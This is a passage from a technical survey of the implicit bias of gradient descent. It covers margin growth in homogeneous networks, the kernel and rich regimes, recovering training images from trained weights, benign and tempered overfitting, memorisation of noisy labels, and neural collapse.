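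The same inequality leads to the KKT points. The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest normalised margin, while r grows without limit, so there must be times when θ turns very slowly relative to its growth. At those times its velocity, a positive combination of the gradients ∇uₙ, points almost exactly along θ, which is the KKT equation up to a small error.

### Margins measured on MNIST

Lyu and Li tested how much the margin grows in practice by using stochastic gradient descent to train two versions of a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST. One version had biases in every layer, and the other had them only in the first. They divided the margin by the product of the lengths of the layers' weight vectors. Their theory also applies to this variant of the normalised margin.

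With a constant step size of 0.01, both versions fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The margin kept growing but reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. Lyu and Li then made the step size inversely proportional to the current loss, with a factor they adjusted after every epoch. The version without later biases then reached a margin of 1.2 × 10⁻³ in 10,000 epochs, and passed the constant-step result before epoch 935. Its training loss fell to about 10⁻⁸⁸², too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so they had to rescale the loss.

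Between epochs 38 and 10,000 of this run, the margin grew 21-fold. The network also became more robust, correctly classifying a larger share of images under small worst-case changes to the pixels. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.3% to 99.1%.

The margin also grew in the version with biases in every layer, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem does not strictly cover the other version either, because that network used ReLUs and was trained with finite, random steps. The experiment therefore suggests that margins grow under broader conditions than the proof assumes.

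### Whether the direction settles

Lyu and Li's theorem describes limit points of the direction but does not establish whether the direction converges. They constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever under gradient flow.

Ji and Telgarsky proved that this cannot happen in the homogeneous networks that engineers use. Their proof requires the network to be definable, a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation. Any combination of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers is definable. The path of θ/||θ|| then has finite length, so the direction of θ converges, and so does the normalised score of every training example. If the gradients of the scores also change smoothly enough, the negative gradient of the loss converges to the same direction as θ.

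Ji and Telgarsky trained a version of AlexNet without biases on CIFAR-10 and plotted the normalised margins of all training examples. The margins levelled off, as the theorem predicts. They also levelled off in DenseNet, a network with biases and skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the following layers. DenseNet is not homogeneous, and Ji and Telgarsky left non-homogeneous networks as an open problem.

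### Very wide two-layer networks

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, which they described by the distribution of the hidden units' weights. They proved that if the units initially cover every direction and gradient flow converges in direction, the limit is the global optimum and not merely a KKT point. It has the largest possible margin for a given variation norm, which is the smallest total weight needed to build the classifier from hidden units of unit length. This norm therefore works like the L1 norm in boosting.

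Training only the output layer gives a different classifier, because the hidden units stay fixed and gradient descent maximises a margin based on the squares of the output weights, as a kernel support vector machine does. The difference matters most when the labels depend on only a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional input. Chizat and Bach proved that, in this case, the margin in the variation norm does not shrink as irrelevant dimensions are added, so their bound on test error does not depend on the dimension either. No such guarantee holds in general for the kernel margin.

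The theorem gives no bound on the training time or on the number of units a finite network would need. It also requires a differentiable network, so it applies to the squared ReLU but not to the ReLU. Chizat and Bach assumed convergence in direction. Ji and Telgarsky's proof of such convergence covers only finite networks, so it does not justify this assumption.

### KKT points with narrow margins

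In a linear classifier, every KKT point is the max-margin solution. The proof of this fails for deep networks because the constraints are no longer linear in the weights. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) found a very small network in which gradient flow converges to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum of the margin problem.

The network has two hidden ReLU units and the score

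v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + v₂ max(0, w₂·x).

The training examples are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with the label +1. Suppose that at the start w₁ has a positive dot product with both inputs, w₂ has a negative one with both, and v₁ is positive. The second unit then outputs zero on both examples, so its gradient is zero, its weights never change, and only the first unit can fit the examples. After rescaling, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2. The second unit's weights are zero in this limit because they stay fixed while the first unit's weights grow. The squared length of θ is 8, and since the order is 2, the normalised margin is 1/8 = 0.125.

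If each unit handled one example, a squared length of 3.88 would be enough, and the margin would be 0.258. If the second unit contributes only a fifth of the score of (−1, ¼), the squared length still falls to 7.59, and any smaller contribution also shortens θ. Gradient flow cannot make these improvements because it never moves the second unit.

With random initial directions and signs, this arrangement occurs in about 0.6% of runs. The problem persists if the inputs move slightly. For inputs that point in more nearly opposite directions, the ratio between the best margin and the one gradient flow reaches can be arbitrarily large. A very wide network would almost certainly contain a unit that responds to only one of the two inputs, which is why Chizat and Bach's covering assumption matters.

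Vardi and colleagues also found cases where the limit is better. Fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum. So do two-layer linear networks without shared weights, as long as no hidden unit's weights vanish in the limit. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, they could guarantee only a local optimum, and only if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example. Even this guarantee can fail for convolutional networks, which share weights between different parts of an image.

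### How the initial scale affects the final margin

The initial weights also affect how soon the limit becomes relevant. If they are large, small relative changes are enough to fit the training data. The gradients of the scores with respect to the weights then barely change, and the network behaves like a linear classifier that takes these gradients as its inputs. Researchers call this the kernel regime. Once the weights have grown well beyond their initial size, the gradients change and the network enters the rich regime, where it approaches the limits described above.

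*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) analysed the transition in diagonal linear networks. Each input has a second set of weights that contributes negatively, so the network can start from β = 0 at any scale. With two layers, βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², and every pᵢ and qᵢ starts at α.

For the single training example at (2, 1), gradient flow on the exponential loss has an exact solution:

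β₁ = 2α² sinh(2s) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(s),

where s increases from zero during training. The hyperbolic sine, sinh(s), is close to s when s is small and close to ½exp(s) when s is large. The ratio β₂/β₁ therefore starts at ½, the Euclidean max-margin direction, and falls towards zero, the L1 max-margin direction. The loss is exp(−2β₁ − β₂), so a larger α means a much smaller loss at the same ratio. The new input from the boosting example, at (−1, 3), changes its label when the ratio drops below ⅓.

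| Initial scale α | Loss when the label of (−1, 3) changes | Loss when β is within 3° of its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³⁵⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶⁸⁰ | 10⁻³⁵⁴³⁴ |

Moroshko and colleagues proved that a D-layer network with large α leaves the kernel regime when log(1/loss) is of order α^D. With two layers, a tenfold increase in α therefore requires a hundred times as many digits of precision in the loss. In their example with three training points in three dimensions, the loss had to fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ at α = 100 before β moved noticeably away from the Euclidean solution. At α = 1, it had to fall to about 10⁻⁴³⁴ before β came close to the L1 solution.

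A smaller initial scale makes the limit easier to reach but slows the start of training, because the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero. In the simulations, deeper networks with the same value of α^D also approached the limit without needing as small a loss.

Real networks are far more complicated than diagonal ones, so these exact losses do not apply to them. But the CIFAR-10 run of 2018 ended with a training loss of 0.00003, and a network with that loss may still be between the two regimes. The late switch between regimes is also one proposed explanation of delayed generalisation, a rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data.

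### Networks that are not homogeneous

Many current networks have biases in every layer, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) or smooth alternatives to the ReLU such as GELU. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to many of these networks. Earlier extensions had covered narrower classes, such as networks that are homogeneous in some of their weights while the others stay fixed.

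Their main condition is that the network must be nearly homogeneous, meaning that its score differs from that of a homogeneous network of order L by at most p(||θ||), where p is a polynomial of degree at most L − 1. In the score a·max(0, w·x) + w·x, for instance, the second term is the difference. Doubling all the weights quadruples the first term but only doubles the second, so the first dominates once the weights are large enough.

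The loss must also fall further than before. For the average exponential loss, the threshold is

exp(−p(||θ||))/n,

which reduces to Lyu and Li's threshold when p is zero. From then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed margin with a correction for p never falls, and the direction of θ converges. If the score is also smooth enough in the weights, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the homogeneous network that remains when the lower-order terms drop out. Cai and colleagues proved similar results for gradient descent with any fixed step size, provided that the loss first becomes small enough for that step size.

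A deep network may take an extremely long time to approach the limit. The length of θ again grows like (log t)^(1/L), which for L = 50 increases by only 3% between t = 100 and t = 10⁹. The lower-order terms would hardly become less important in that time, so the homogeneous network in the theorem may be a poor description of the one engineers use.

The theorem also excludes normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, and softmax attention, a central component of standard transformers. The outputs of both stay bounded as their weights grow, which the definition of near-homogeneity does not allow. ResNet, a widely used image network with residual connections, qualifies only without its normalisation layers.

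### Recovering training images from the weights

If training brings a network close to a KKT point, its weights should nearly satisfy θ = Σ λₙ∇uₙ(θ). In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) used this equation to recover training images from the weights.

They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 500 images to separate either animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 or odd from even digits in MNIST. Only the first layer had biases, and its weights started very small, with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴. After a million steps of gradient descent on the full training set, each network had zero training error and a training loss below 10⁻⁶.

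To reconstruct the images, Haim and colleagues started with 1,000 images of random noise, assigned half of them to each class, and gave each a random coefficient λ. They adjusted the images and coefficients to bring the sum Σ λₙ∇uₙ(θ) as close as possible to the known weights, while penalising negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, and each contributes one equation. The 500 training images contain about 1.5 million colour values, so there are more equations than unknowns.

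The method recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable. Haim and colleagues picked the best from 100 attempts by comparing the results with the real training set, which an attacker could not do. Still, recognisable copies of particular training images would not emerge from noise by chance, so the result is good evidence that these networks came near a KKT point.

Several details also fit the theory. Good reconstructions came from images at or near the margin, as expected, since all other images have λ = 0 and so contribute nothing to the equation. Small initial weights and longer training both improved the reconstructions. The method even worked on a network with biases in all its hidden layers. These results don't establish that the margins were as wide as possible, because the same equation holds at KKT points with narrow margins.

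The equation alone does not always identify the training set. In the two-point example from the section on the linear theorem, the max-margin vector is (1, ½), but a training set with a single example at (0.8, 0.4) gives the same vector. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) uses the term "KKT set" for any set of inputs, whatever its size, that satisfies the equation with non-negative coefficients. Haim and colleagues had no proof that their solutions were unique and could not fully explain why the search found real images.

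*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to networks with more than two classes. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), all such reconstructions have been limited to simple, mostly fully connected networks trained on at most a few thousand examples. *ImpMIA* applies the KKT conditions to the easier task of identifying which examples in a given pool were in the training set. It selects the examples that best satisfy the conditions.

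## Why memorised wrong labels can leave test accuracy intact

A network whose weights contain recognisable training images has also stored the labels of those images, including any wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues had already found that networks trained on partly random labels fit all of them and still learn the real pattern. Researchers call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly with little or no harm to its test accuracy. In high dimensions, a linear classifier can put every mislabelled example on the side of its wrong label with almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. The max-margin solution has to put them there, which makes benign overfitting hard to reconcile with the idea that a wide margin is what makes a classifier good.

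### An example in 100,000 dimensions

Suppose each input is x = yμ + z, where y is the correct label (+1 or −1), μ is a fixed vector with ||μ||² = 200, and z is random noise with d = 100,000 independent entries of variance 1. The two classes are then centred on μ and −μ. These centres are about 14 units from the origin, while a typical input is about 316 units from it. The training set has n = 100 examples, 10 of which have flipped labels.

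Let w be the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its given label. The first gradient descent step from w = 0 points in the same direction. The 90 correctly labelled examples each add μ to the sum and the 10 flipped ones each subtract μ, so w is 80μ plus the sum of the 100 noise vectors, each with a random sign.

A new input gets a score of 80||μ||² = 16,000 in favour of its correct label, plus noise. Most of the noise comes from the dot products of the input's own z with the 100 stored noise vectors, which add up to a random number of size √(nd) ≈ 3,200. Smaller terms bring the noise's standard deviation to about 3,400. The signal is 4.8 times as large, so w mislabels about one new input in a million.

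For a training example, one of the stored noise vectors is its own, z. The dot product of z with itself is about 100,000, and it always counts towards the label the example had in training. A flipped example therefore scores about 100,000 − 16,000 = 84,000 in favour of its wrong label, which means w has memorised it. A correctly labelled example scores about 116,000 in favour of its correct label, so the training error measured on the given labels is zero.

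The wrong labels do little harm because w stores each one along its example's noise vector, which is nearly orthogonal to the noise vector of a new input. The dot product of two different examples' noise vectors is only about 316 in size, compared with 100,000 for a noise vector with itself. Each flipped label also lowers the signal for new inputs by 400, from a maximum of 20,000, but the other examples contribute far more than that.

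For other values, the signal is roughly n||μ||² and the noise √(nd). New inputs get the right label if the signal is much larger than the noise, which means that ||μ||² is much larger than √(d/n). The sum memorises the flipped examples if d is much larger than n||μ||². Together, these conditions are

√(d/n) ≪ ||μ||² ≪ d/n.

In the example, the two limits are 32 and 1,000. The upper limit is √(d/n) times the lower one, so the range disappears as d approaches n. The table shows one value below the range, one inside it and one above it.

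| Squared length of μ | Signal on a new input | Noise on a new input | Error on new inputs | Score of a flipped example for its wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 31% | 98,400 |
| 200 | 16,000 | 3,400 | 0.0001% | 84,000 |
| 2,000 | 160,000 | 4,800 | almost 0 | −60,000 |

In the first row, w memorises everything and learns little. In the last row, the signal is so strong that w gives the flipped examples their correct labels and therefore no longer interpolates.

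### The max-margin solution in the example

Gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually turns towards the max-margin solution, which in this example is close to the simple sum. One candidate for that solution is the shortest w that gives every training example a u of exactly 1. The examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they enter this w with similar coefficients, about 0.87/d for the correctly labelled ones and 1.13/d for the flipped ones. Every coefficient is positive, so w meets the KKT conditions of the hard-margin problem and is the max-margin solution, with all 100 examples as support vectors. It mislabels about four new inputs in a million.

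The upper limit on ||μ||² applies only to the simple sum. When ||μ||² is 2,000, the max-margin solution gives the flipped examples more than three times the coefficient of the others. It memorises all the flipped labels and still makes almost no mistakes on new inputs.

The size of the margin does not explain this success. The normalised margin is 33.5 in the example, and it would be 31.6 if all 100 labels were random, which would make the classifier useless. Divided by the length of the inputs, both margins are about 1/√n. The margin bounds from the first section are of order 1/(γ²n), which is about 1 for margins of this size, too large to guarantee anything.

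Implicit bias determines which interpolating solution training reaches, but whether that solution is harmless depends on the data. If we add to the max-margin w any vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, the training scores stay at 1. The error on new inputs rises to 45%, because the signal there is only 0.13 and the added vector contributes a random number of size about 1. Gradient descent never moves w in such a direction. But when ||μ||² is 20, the max-margin solution it reaches still mislabels 31% of new inputs.

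### Kernel machines that fit noisy labels

Much of this theory grew out of experiments with kernel machines. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−||x − x′||²/(2σ²)). A kernel machine scores a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. With the Gaussian kernel, this is a linear classifier in an infinite-dimensional space, and it can fit any labels as long as no input appears twice with different ones.

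Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, fitted kernel machines to six real and two synthetic datasets. The machines that fitted every training label had the lowest test error or came close to it. On a synthetic dataset with two well-separated classes, they reached the lowest possible test error when 1% of the labels were noisy, and were slightly above it at 10%. On MNIST and the other synthetic dataset, they still did well above chance with 80% label noise.

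These results showed that benign overfitting does not require a deep network. They also ruled out many explanations based on the length of the weight vector. Belkin and colleagues proved that a Gaussian kernel machine can fit noisy labels with a fixed margin only if its weight vector grows almost exponentially with a power of n. Most of the available bounds on test error grow with that length, so they become meaningless. On the well-separated dataset, 1% label noise made the weight vector more than ten times as long, but the classifier still reached the best possible error.

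How easily a kernel machine memorises labels did not seem to affect its test error. On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel needed 873 passes through the data to fit random labels, while the Laplacian kernel, which uses the distance between inputs instead of its square, needed only 7. The two had very similar test errors when trained on noisy labels.

### How many directions it takes to absorb the noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when interpolation is harmless for a linear model that predicts numbers. They studied the shortest weight vector that fits all n noisy training values, which is the one gradient descent reaches from zero. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For each k, define

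r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

Both quantities count the directions after the first k, giving less weight to those with little variance. If p directions remain and all have the same variance, both equal p. Now let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is small compared with n, label noise of variance σ² raises the expected squared error by an amount of order

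σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The second is the error from memorising the noise, and it is small if the weak directions far outnumber the examples. Suppose 10 directions have variance 1, another 100,000 have variance 0.0001, and n is 1,000. Both terms are then 0.01, so the noise adds about 2% of σ² to the test error, up to constants. With only 1,000 weak directions, no k satisfies the condition, and the noise adds at least a constant fraction of σ², however strong the pattern in the data.

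The total variance of the weak directions must also be small compared with n, or they absorb part of the real pattern along with the noise. This is very restrictive in a space of infinitely many dimensions. If the variances λ_k fall like a power of 1/k, possibly with logarithmic factors, overfitting is benign only when they shrink barely fast enough to have a finite sum. In finite dimensions, the variances can fall quickly, provided that every input also contains a little noise of equal variance in far more than n directions.

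The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. Its proof assumes that the inputs are built from independent components, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that even networks in the kernel regime violate this assumption.

The result also depends on which norm defines "shortest". Boosting and gradient descent lead to solutions that are shortest in different norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies several norms besides the Euclidean one. With the L1 norm, for instance, whether overfitting is benign can depend heavily on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

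### Exact test errors for max-margin classifiers

*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) gives exact formulas for this error instead of bounds. The formulas assume Gaussian inputs and labels that depend partly on chance, and they apply in the limit where n and the number of features p grow in a fixed ratio. They already match simulations when n and p are a few hundred.

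One application is a model of a network whose hidden units have fixed random weights, so training changes only the output layer. The test error falls steadily as the number of hidden units grows, and is lowest when they far outnumber the examples. In that limit, the max-margin classifier behaves like a linear classifier with a soft margin, which can violate the margin on some examples in return for a penalty. The network still fits every label because the extra random features accommodate the exceptions, much as the noise dimensions do in the example above. The formulas for this case come from a simplified model, and Montanari and colleagues only conjectured that it has the same test error as the network.

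*A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2020) uses similar methods to follow gradient descent on the logistic loss as the number of features, p, increases. The training data become separable once the ratio p/n passes a threshold, which is always less than ½. In the paper's main illustration, the test error fell, rose and fell again as p grew (double descent), and was lowest in the separable range. Each new feature in this model also carries information about the label, so this result doesn't show that interpolation itself helps.

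### Classification tolerates more noise than regression

Every training point in the 100,000-dimensional example was a support vector. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) that this happens in linear models with Gaussian inputs and enough overparameterisation. The max-margin solution is then also the shortest weight vector whose outputs exactly equal the labels, +1 and −1. Gradient descent from zero therefore leads to the same classifier with the logistic loss as with the squared loss.

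The max-margin solution can fail at regression and still succeed at classification. In the example, it gives training examples a score of exactly 1 for their given label, but gives new inputs only about 0.13 for their correct label. The scores on new inputs are poor predictions of the number 1, with a mean squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero and 0.005 for the best linear model. Classification is still nearly perfect because it depends only on the sign of the score.

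Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, studied a general version of the example, and even let an adversary choose which labels to flip. If a share η of the labels is wrong in both the training and the test data, they proved that the max-margin solution has a test error of at most

η + exp(−c||μ||⁴/d),

where c is a constant. No classifier can do better than η if the flips are random, so the second term is the cost of everything else, including memorisation. The proof requires d to be at least of order n² log n and also of order n||μ||², which is the upper limit derived above.

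In a simulation with 100 training examples, 5% flipped labels and 100 weakly informative features, Chatterji and Long added more and more features that were random coin flips. The training error was zero in every run. The test error first fell, because w could fit the wrong labels using the useless features, and later rose as the noise from those features outweighed the signal.

Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, improved the second term to

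exp(−c n||μ||⁴ / (n||μ||² + d)).

The fraction is the square of the signal-to-noise ratio in the example without flipped labels. When d is the larger term in the denominator, the exponent is large exactly when ||μ||² is well above √(d/n), which confirms the lower limit. For Gaussian noise, Cao and colleagues also proved lower bounds on the error that match up to constants. Their model has no flipped labels, but the two clouds overlap, so the training set can still contain examples that the best classifier would get wrong. The max-margin solution fits those too.

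### Two-layer networks

*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) extends the result to networks with one hidden layer of any width. Gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, using the logistic loss. The activation is a smooth version of the leaky ReLU, which scales negative numbers down instead of replacing them with zero. The data are again two clouds with a small share η of wrong labels. The network reaches zero training error, and its test error is at most η + 2 exp(−n||μ||⁴/(Cd)), where C is a constant.

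The main danger is that the mislabelled examples come to dominate the gradient, because they are the hardest to fit and their losses could stay high while the others shrink. Frei and colleagues proved that the losses of all examples instead fall at roughly the same rate. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, a weight update that lowers the loss on one example has little effect on the rest. The proof does not rely on the kernel regime, since the weights move far from their starting values after a single step.

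The result covers only data that a linear classifier could handle equally well, and it again requires d to be larger than n² log n by a constant factor. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so d is 3,072 and n² is 2.5 billion. Benign overfitting in networks trained on real images therefore needs another explanation, or else the overfitting harms test accuracy more than it does in these models.

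### Tempered overfitting

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar and colleagues distinguished three outcomes for a model that fits noisy data exactly as the amount of data grows. Its test error can approach the lowest possible value (benign), settle at a higher one (tempered), or become as bad as guessing (catastrophic). They argued that neural networks are usually tempered. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

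The simplest tempered method is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which interpolates by construction because it gives each input the label of the closest training example. Belkin and colleagues cite a 1967 proof that, with enough data, its error is at most twice the lowest possible. Suppose the two classes do not overlap but 10% of all labels are flipped at random. The classifier then copies a wrong label for 10% of new inputs, and 10% of the new inputs' own recorded labels are also wrong. The copied and recorded labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which gives an error of 18%. The best possible classifier would have an error of 10%.

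A nearest-neighbour classifier bases each prediction on the closest training example, so a wrong label determines the prediction for every new input closest to that example. In the 100,000-dimensional example, all 100 training examples contribute to each prediction, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. A real network may lie between the two, with memorised labels affecting predictions for similar inputs but not for every input.

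### Rare examples that are worth memorising

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that memorisation can be not just harmless but necessary for good accuracy. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare subtypes, such as unusual breeds in a collection of dog photographs, and many of these subtypes appear only once in a large training set. A learner cannot tell from the data whether such an example is a rare case with the correct label or is mislabelled.

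Suppose that 10% of new inputs belong to subtypes that appear exactly once in the training set, and that the general pattern doesn't help classify them. A two-class classifier that ignores isolated examples guesses on these inputs and gets half of them right. One that memorises the isolated examples and recognises new members of the same subtypes still gets 90% of them right when a tenth of the training labels are wrong. Its overall accuracy is therefore 4 percentage points higher.

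In this argument, memorisation helps because it influences predictions on a few similar inputs and most of the labels are correct, whereas memorised labels in the high-dimensional example are harmless because they hardly influence any new input. Fitting every example can therefore lower accuracy on a dataset with many errors and raise it on one with many rare cases. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) cites later work by Feldman and Zhang that found such a benefit on real long-tailed data.

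### Where networks store what they memorise

Anagnostidis and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, randomly cropping, recolouring and blending the images at every step. The networks eventually fitted all the labels of the original images. To test what the earlier layers had learned, the researchers removed the last layers and classified test images by their nearest neighbours in the remaining representation, using the true labels. For a ResNet, this gave 76.2% accuracy, compared with 40.6% before training and 12.4% after training on random labels with unaltered images. The earlier layers had learned useful features while the last layers memorised the labels. The complete network was still useless as a classifier because its output followed the random labels.

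Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, treated memorisation as part of the task. In their model, most training labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random, representing isolated facts. A good learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the facts. In their calculations, a linear classifier could not do both well, but a kernel machine could, because the linear part of the kernel learns the rule and the nonlinear part stores the facts.

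A derivation for the squared loss gives the balance between the kernel's two parts at which memorising does not raise the error on the rule. With 10% random labels and 2.2 examples per dimension, a kernel with this balance fits every label and has an error of 20.8% on the rule. No weight penalty would lower that error, and the best possible method has an error of 20.1%. With any other balance, a kernel machine that fits every label does worse on the rule.

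Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks on correctly labelled cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and 1,228 randomly labelled automobiles. They froze the learned features and refitted only the output layer, varying the weight penalty. In a four-layer network, the output layer with the lowest test error on cats and dogs still reproduced all 1,228 random labels. In a two-layer network, the output layer with the lowest test error failed to reproduce some of them. The network could easily separate the automobiles because they look quite different from cats and dogs, so mislabelled cats would have been a harder test.

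Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting points on CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels, so there was no rule to learn. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images they disagreed more as training went on, even as each became more confident in its own predictions. Over many starting points, the predicted label of a test image was equally likely to be any of the ten classes, so the memorised labels did not push new images towards any particular class. If some labels had been correct, the real pattern would have had to outweigh these confident but arbitrary predictions.

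However, the networks did not store each example independently. With a fixed batch size, they needed about 35 + 75,000/n passes to fit 95% of the random labels on n images. That is 59 passes for 3,125 images but only 36 for 50,000, even though each extra image came with another arbitrary label. Attri and Guth found that the number of passes also fell as n grew when they replaced the images with random pixels, so the effect does not require the images to have common structure. They cannot yet explain it.

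## What neural networks gain in accuracy after zero training error

Attri and Guth trained their networks only on random labels. With correct labels, training past zero training error usually raises test accuracy, though seldom by much. Margins tend to grow during the same period, so the gain could come from the larger margins or from something else that changes late in training.

### Seven datasets and three architectures

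Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image networks on seven standard datasets with the cross-entropy loss. VGG is a plain stack of layers, while the other two have skip connections. Training lasted 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet. The table gives the test accuracy (%) when the training error first reached zero and at the last epoch.

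| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
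| STL-10 (10 classes) | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairs and fell in three, two of them on ImageNet. The median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. The mean was 0.50, but three gains of about 3 points account for most of it, and the other 18 pairs gained only 0.10 points on average. VGG improved on every dataset, by 1.2 points on average, while DenseNet's gains and losses almost cancelled out. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet classified only five more images correctly out of 10,000.

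"Zero error" is also approximate here. Papyan and colleagues set the threshold at 99.9% training accuracy, and at 99.6% for ImageNet, because wrong labels in some datasets can prevent perfect memorisation. At that point, a network could still misclassify up to 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and up to 2,400 of the 600,000 ImageNet images.

The networks also became more robust. For 100 test images per pair, Papyan and colleagues estimated the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the predicted label. Most of the growth in this distance came after zero training error. The distance measures how far test images are from the decision boundary, so it is more directly related to the margin than test accuracy is.

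### Other explanations for the gain

Papyan and colleagues chose their runs in a way that favours late improvement. For each pair they tried 25 initial step sizes, or ten on ImageNet, and kept the run with the lowest test error at the last epoch. Suppose all 25 runs were equally good, and the measured accuracy of each fluctuated independently between epochs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The best final result would be about 0.2 points above average. The same run's earlier result would have no such advantage, so selection alone would produce an apparent gain of about 0.2 points. The actual bias is probably smaller, because the step sizes ranged from 0.0001 to 0.25 and many would have done clearly worse.

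Papyan and colleagues also divided the step size by ten after a third of the epochs and again after two thirds (after a half and three quarters on ImageNet). Smaller steps reduce the random fluctuations that come from training on small batches, which can raise accuracy by itself. If a network reached zero error before one of these cuts, the table's gain from longer training includes any improvement from the cut.

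Finally, every run used weight decay, which penalises large weights, whereas the max-margin theorem describes training without such a penalty. The unregularised CIFAR-10 run of 2018 is closer to the theorem's setting, and its late gain was only 0.2 points. Separating these causes would require repeating the 21 comparisons with a constant step size and no weight decay, and choosing the runs without looking at the test set.

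### Neural collapse

The networks' internal representations changed much more than their accuracy. The last layer of each network is a linear classifier, and its input is a vector of numbers called features, which the earlier layers compute from the image. Papyan and colleagues found four regularities that became more exact as training went on, and named them neural collapse:

- The features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
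- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and spread out as evenly as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and 96.4° for ten.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class becomes proportional to that class's mean.
- The network increasingly assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

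Under the multiclass theorem of Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent with fixed features turns the last layer towards the max-margin solution. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the first two regularities hold, so that the features have fully collapsed and the means are evenly spread, this solution also has the last two.

Three classes are enough to show why. Let the class means m₁, m₂ and m₃ be vectors of length 1 at angles of 120°. The hard-margin problem looks for the shortest weight vectors that satisfy

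(w_y − w_k)·m_y ≥ 1 for every pair of classes y and k.

This problem has only one solution. Reflecting the picture across the line through m₁ swaps the other two classes but leaves the problem unchanged, so w₁ must lie on that line. By the same argument, each class's weight vector is a·m, where m is the class mean and a is the same for all three. Since m_y·m_y = 1 and m_y·m_k = −½, the constraint becomes 1.5a ≥ 1, and the shortest solution has a = ⅔. The class with the highest score is then the one whose mean has the largest dot product with the features, which is also the nearest mean because the means have equal lengths.

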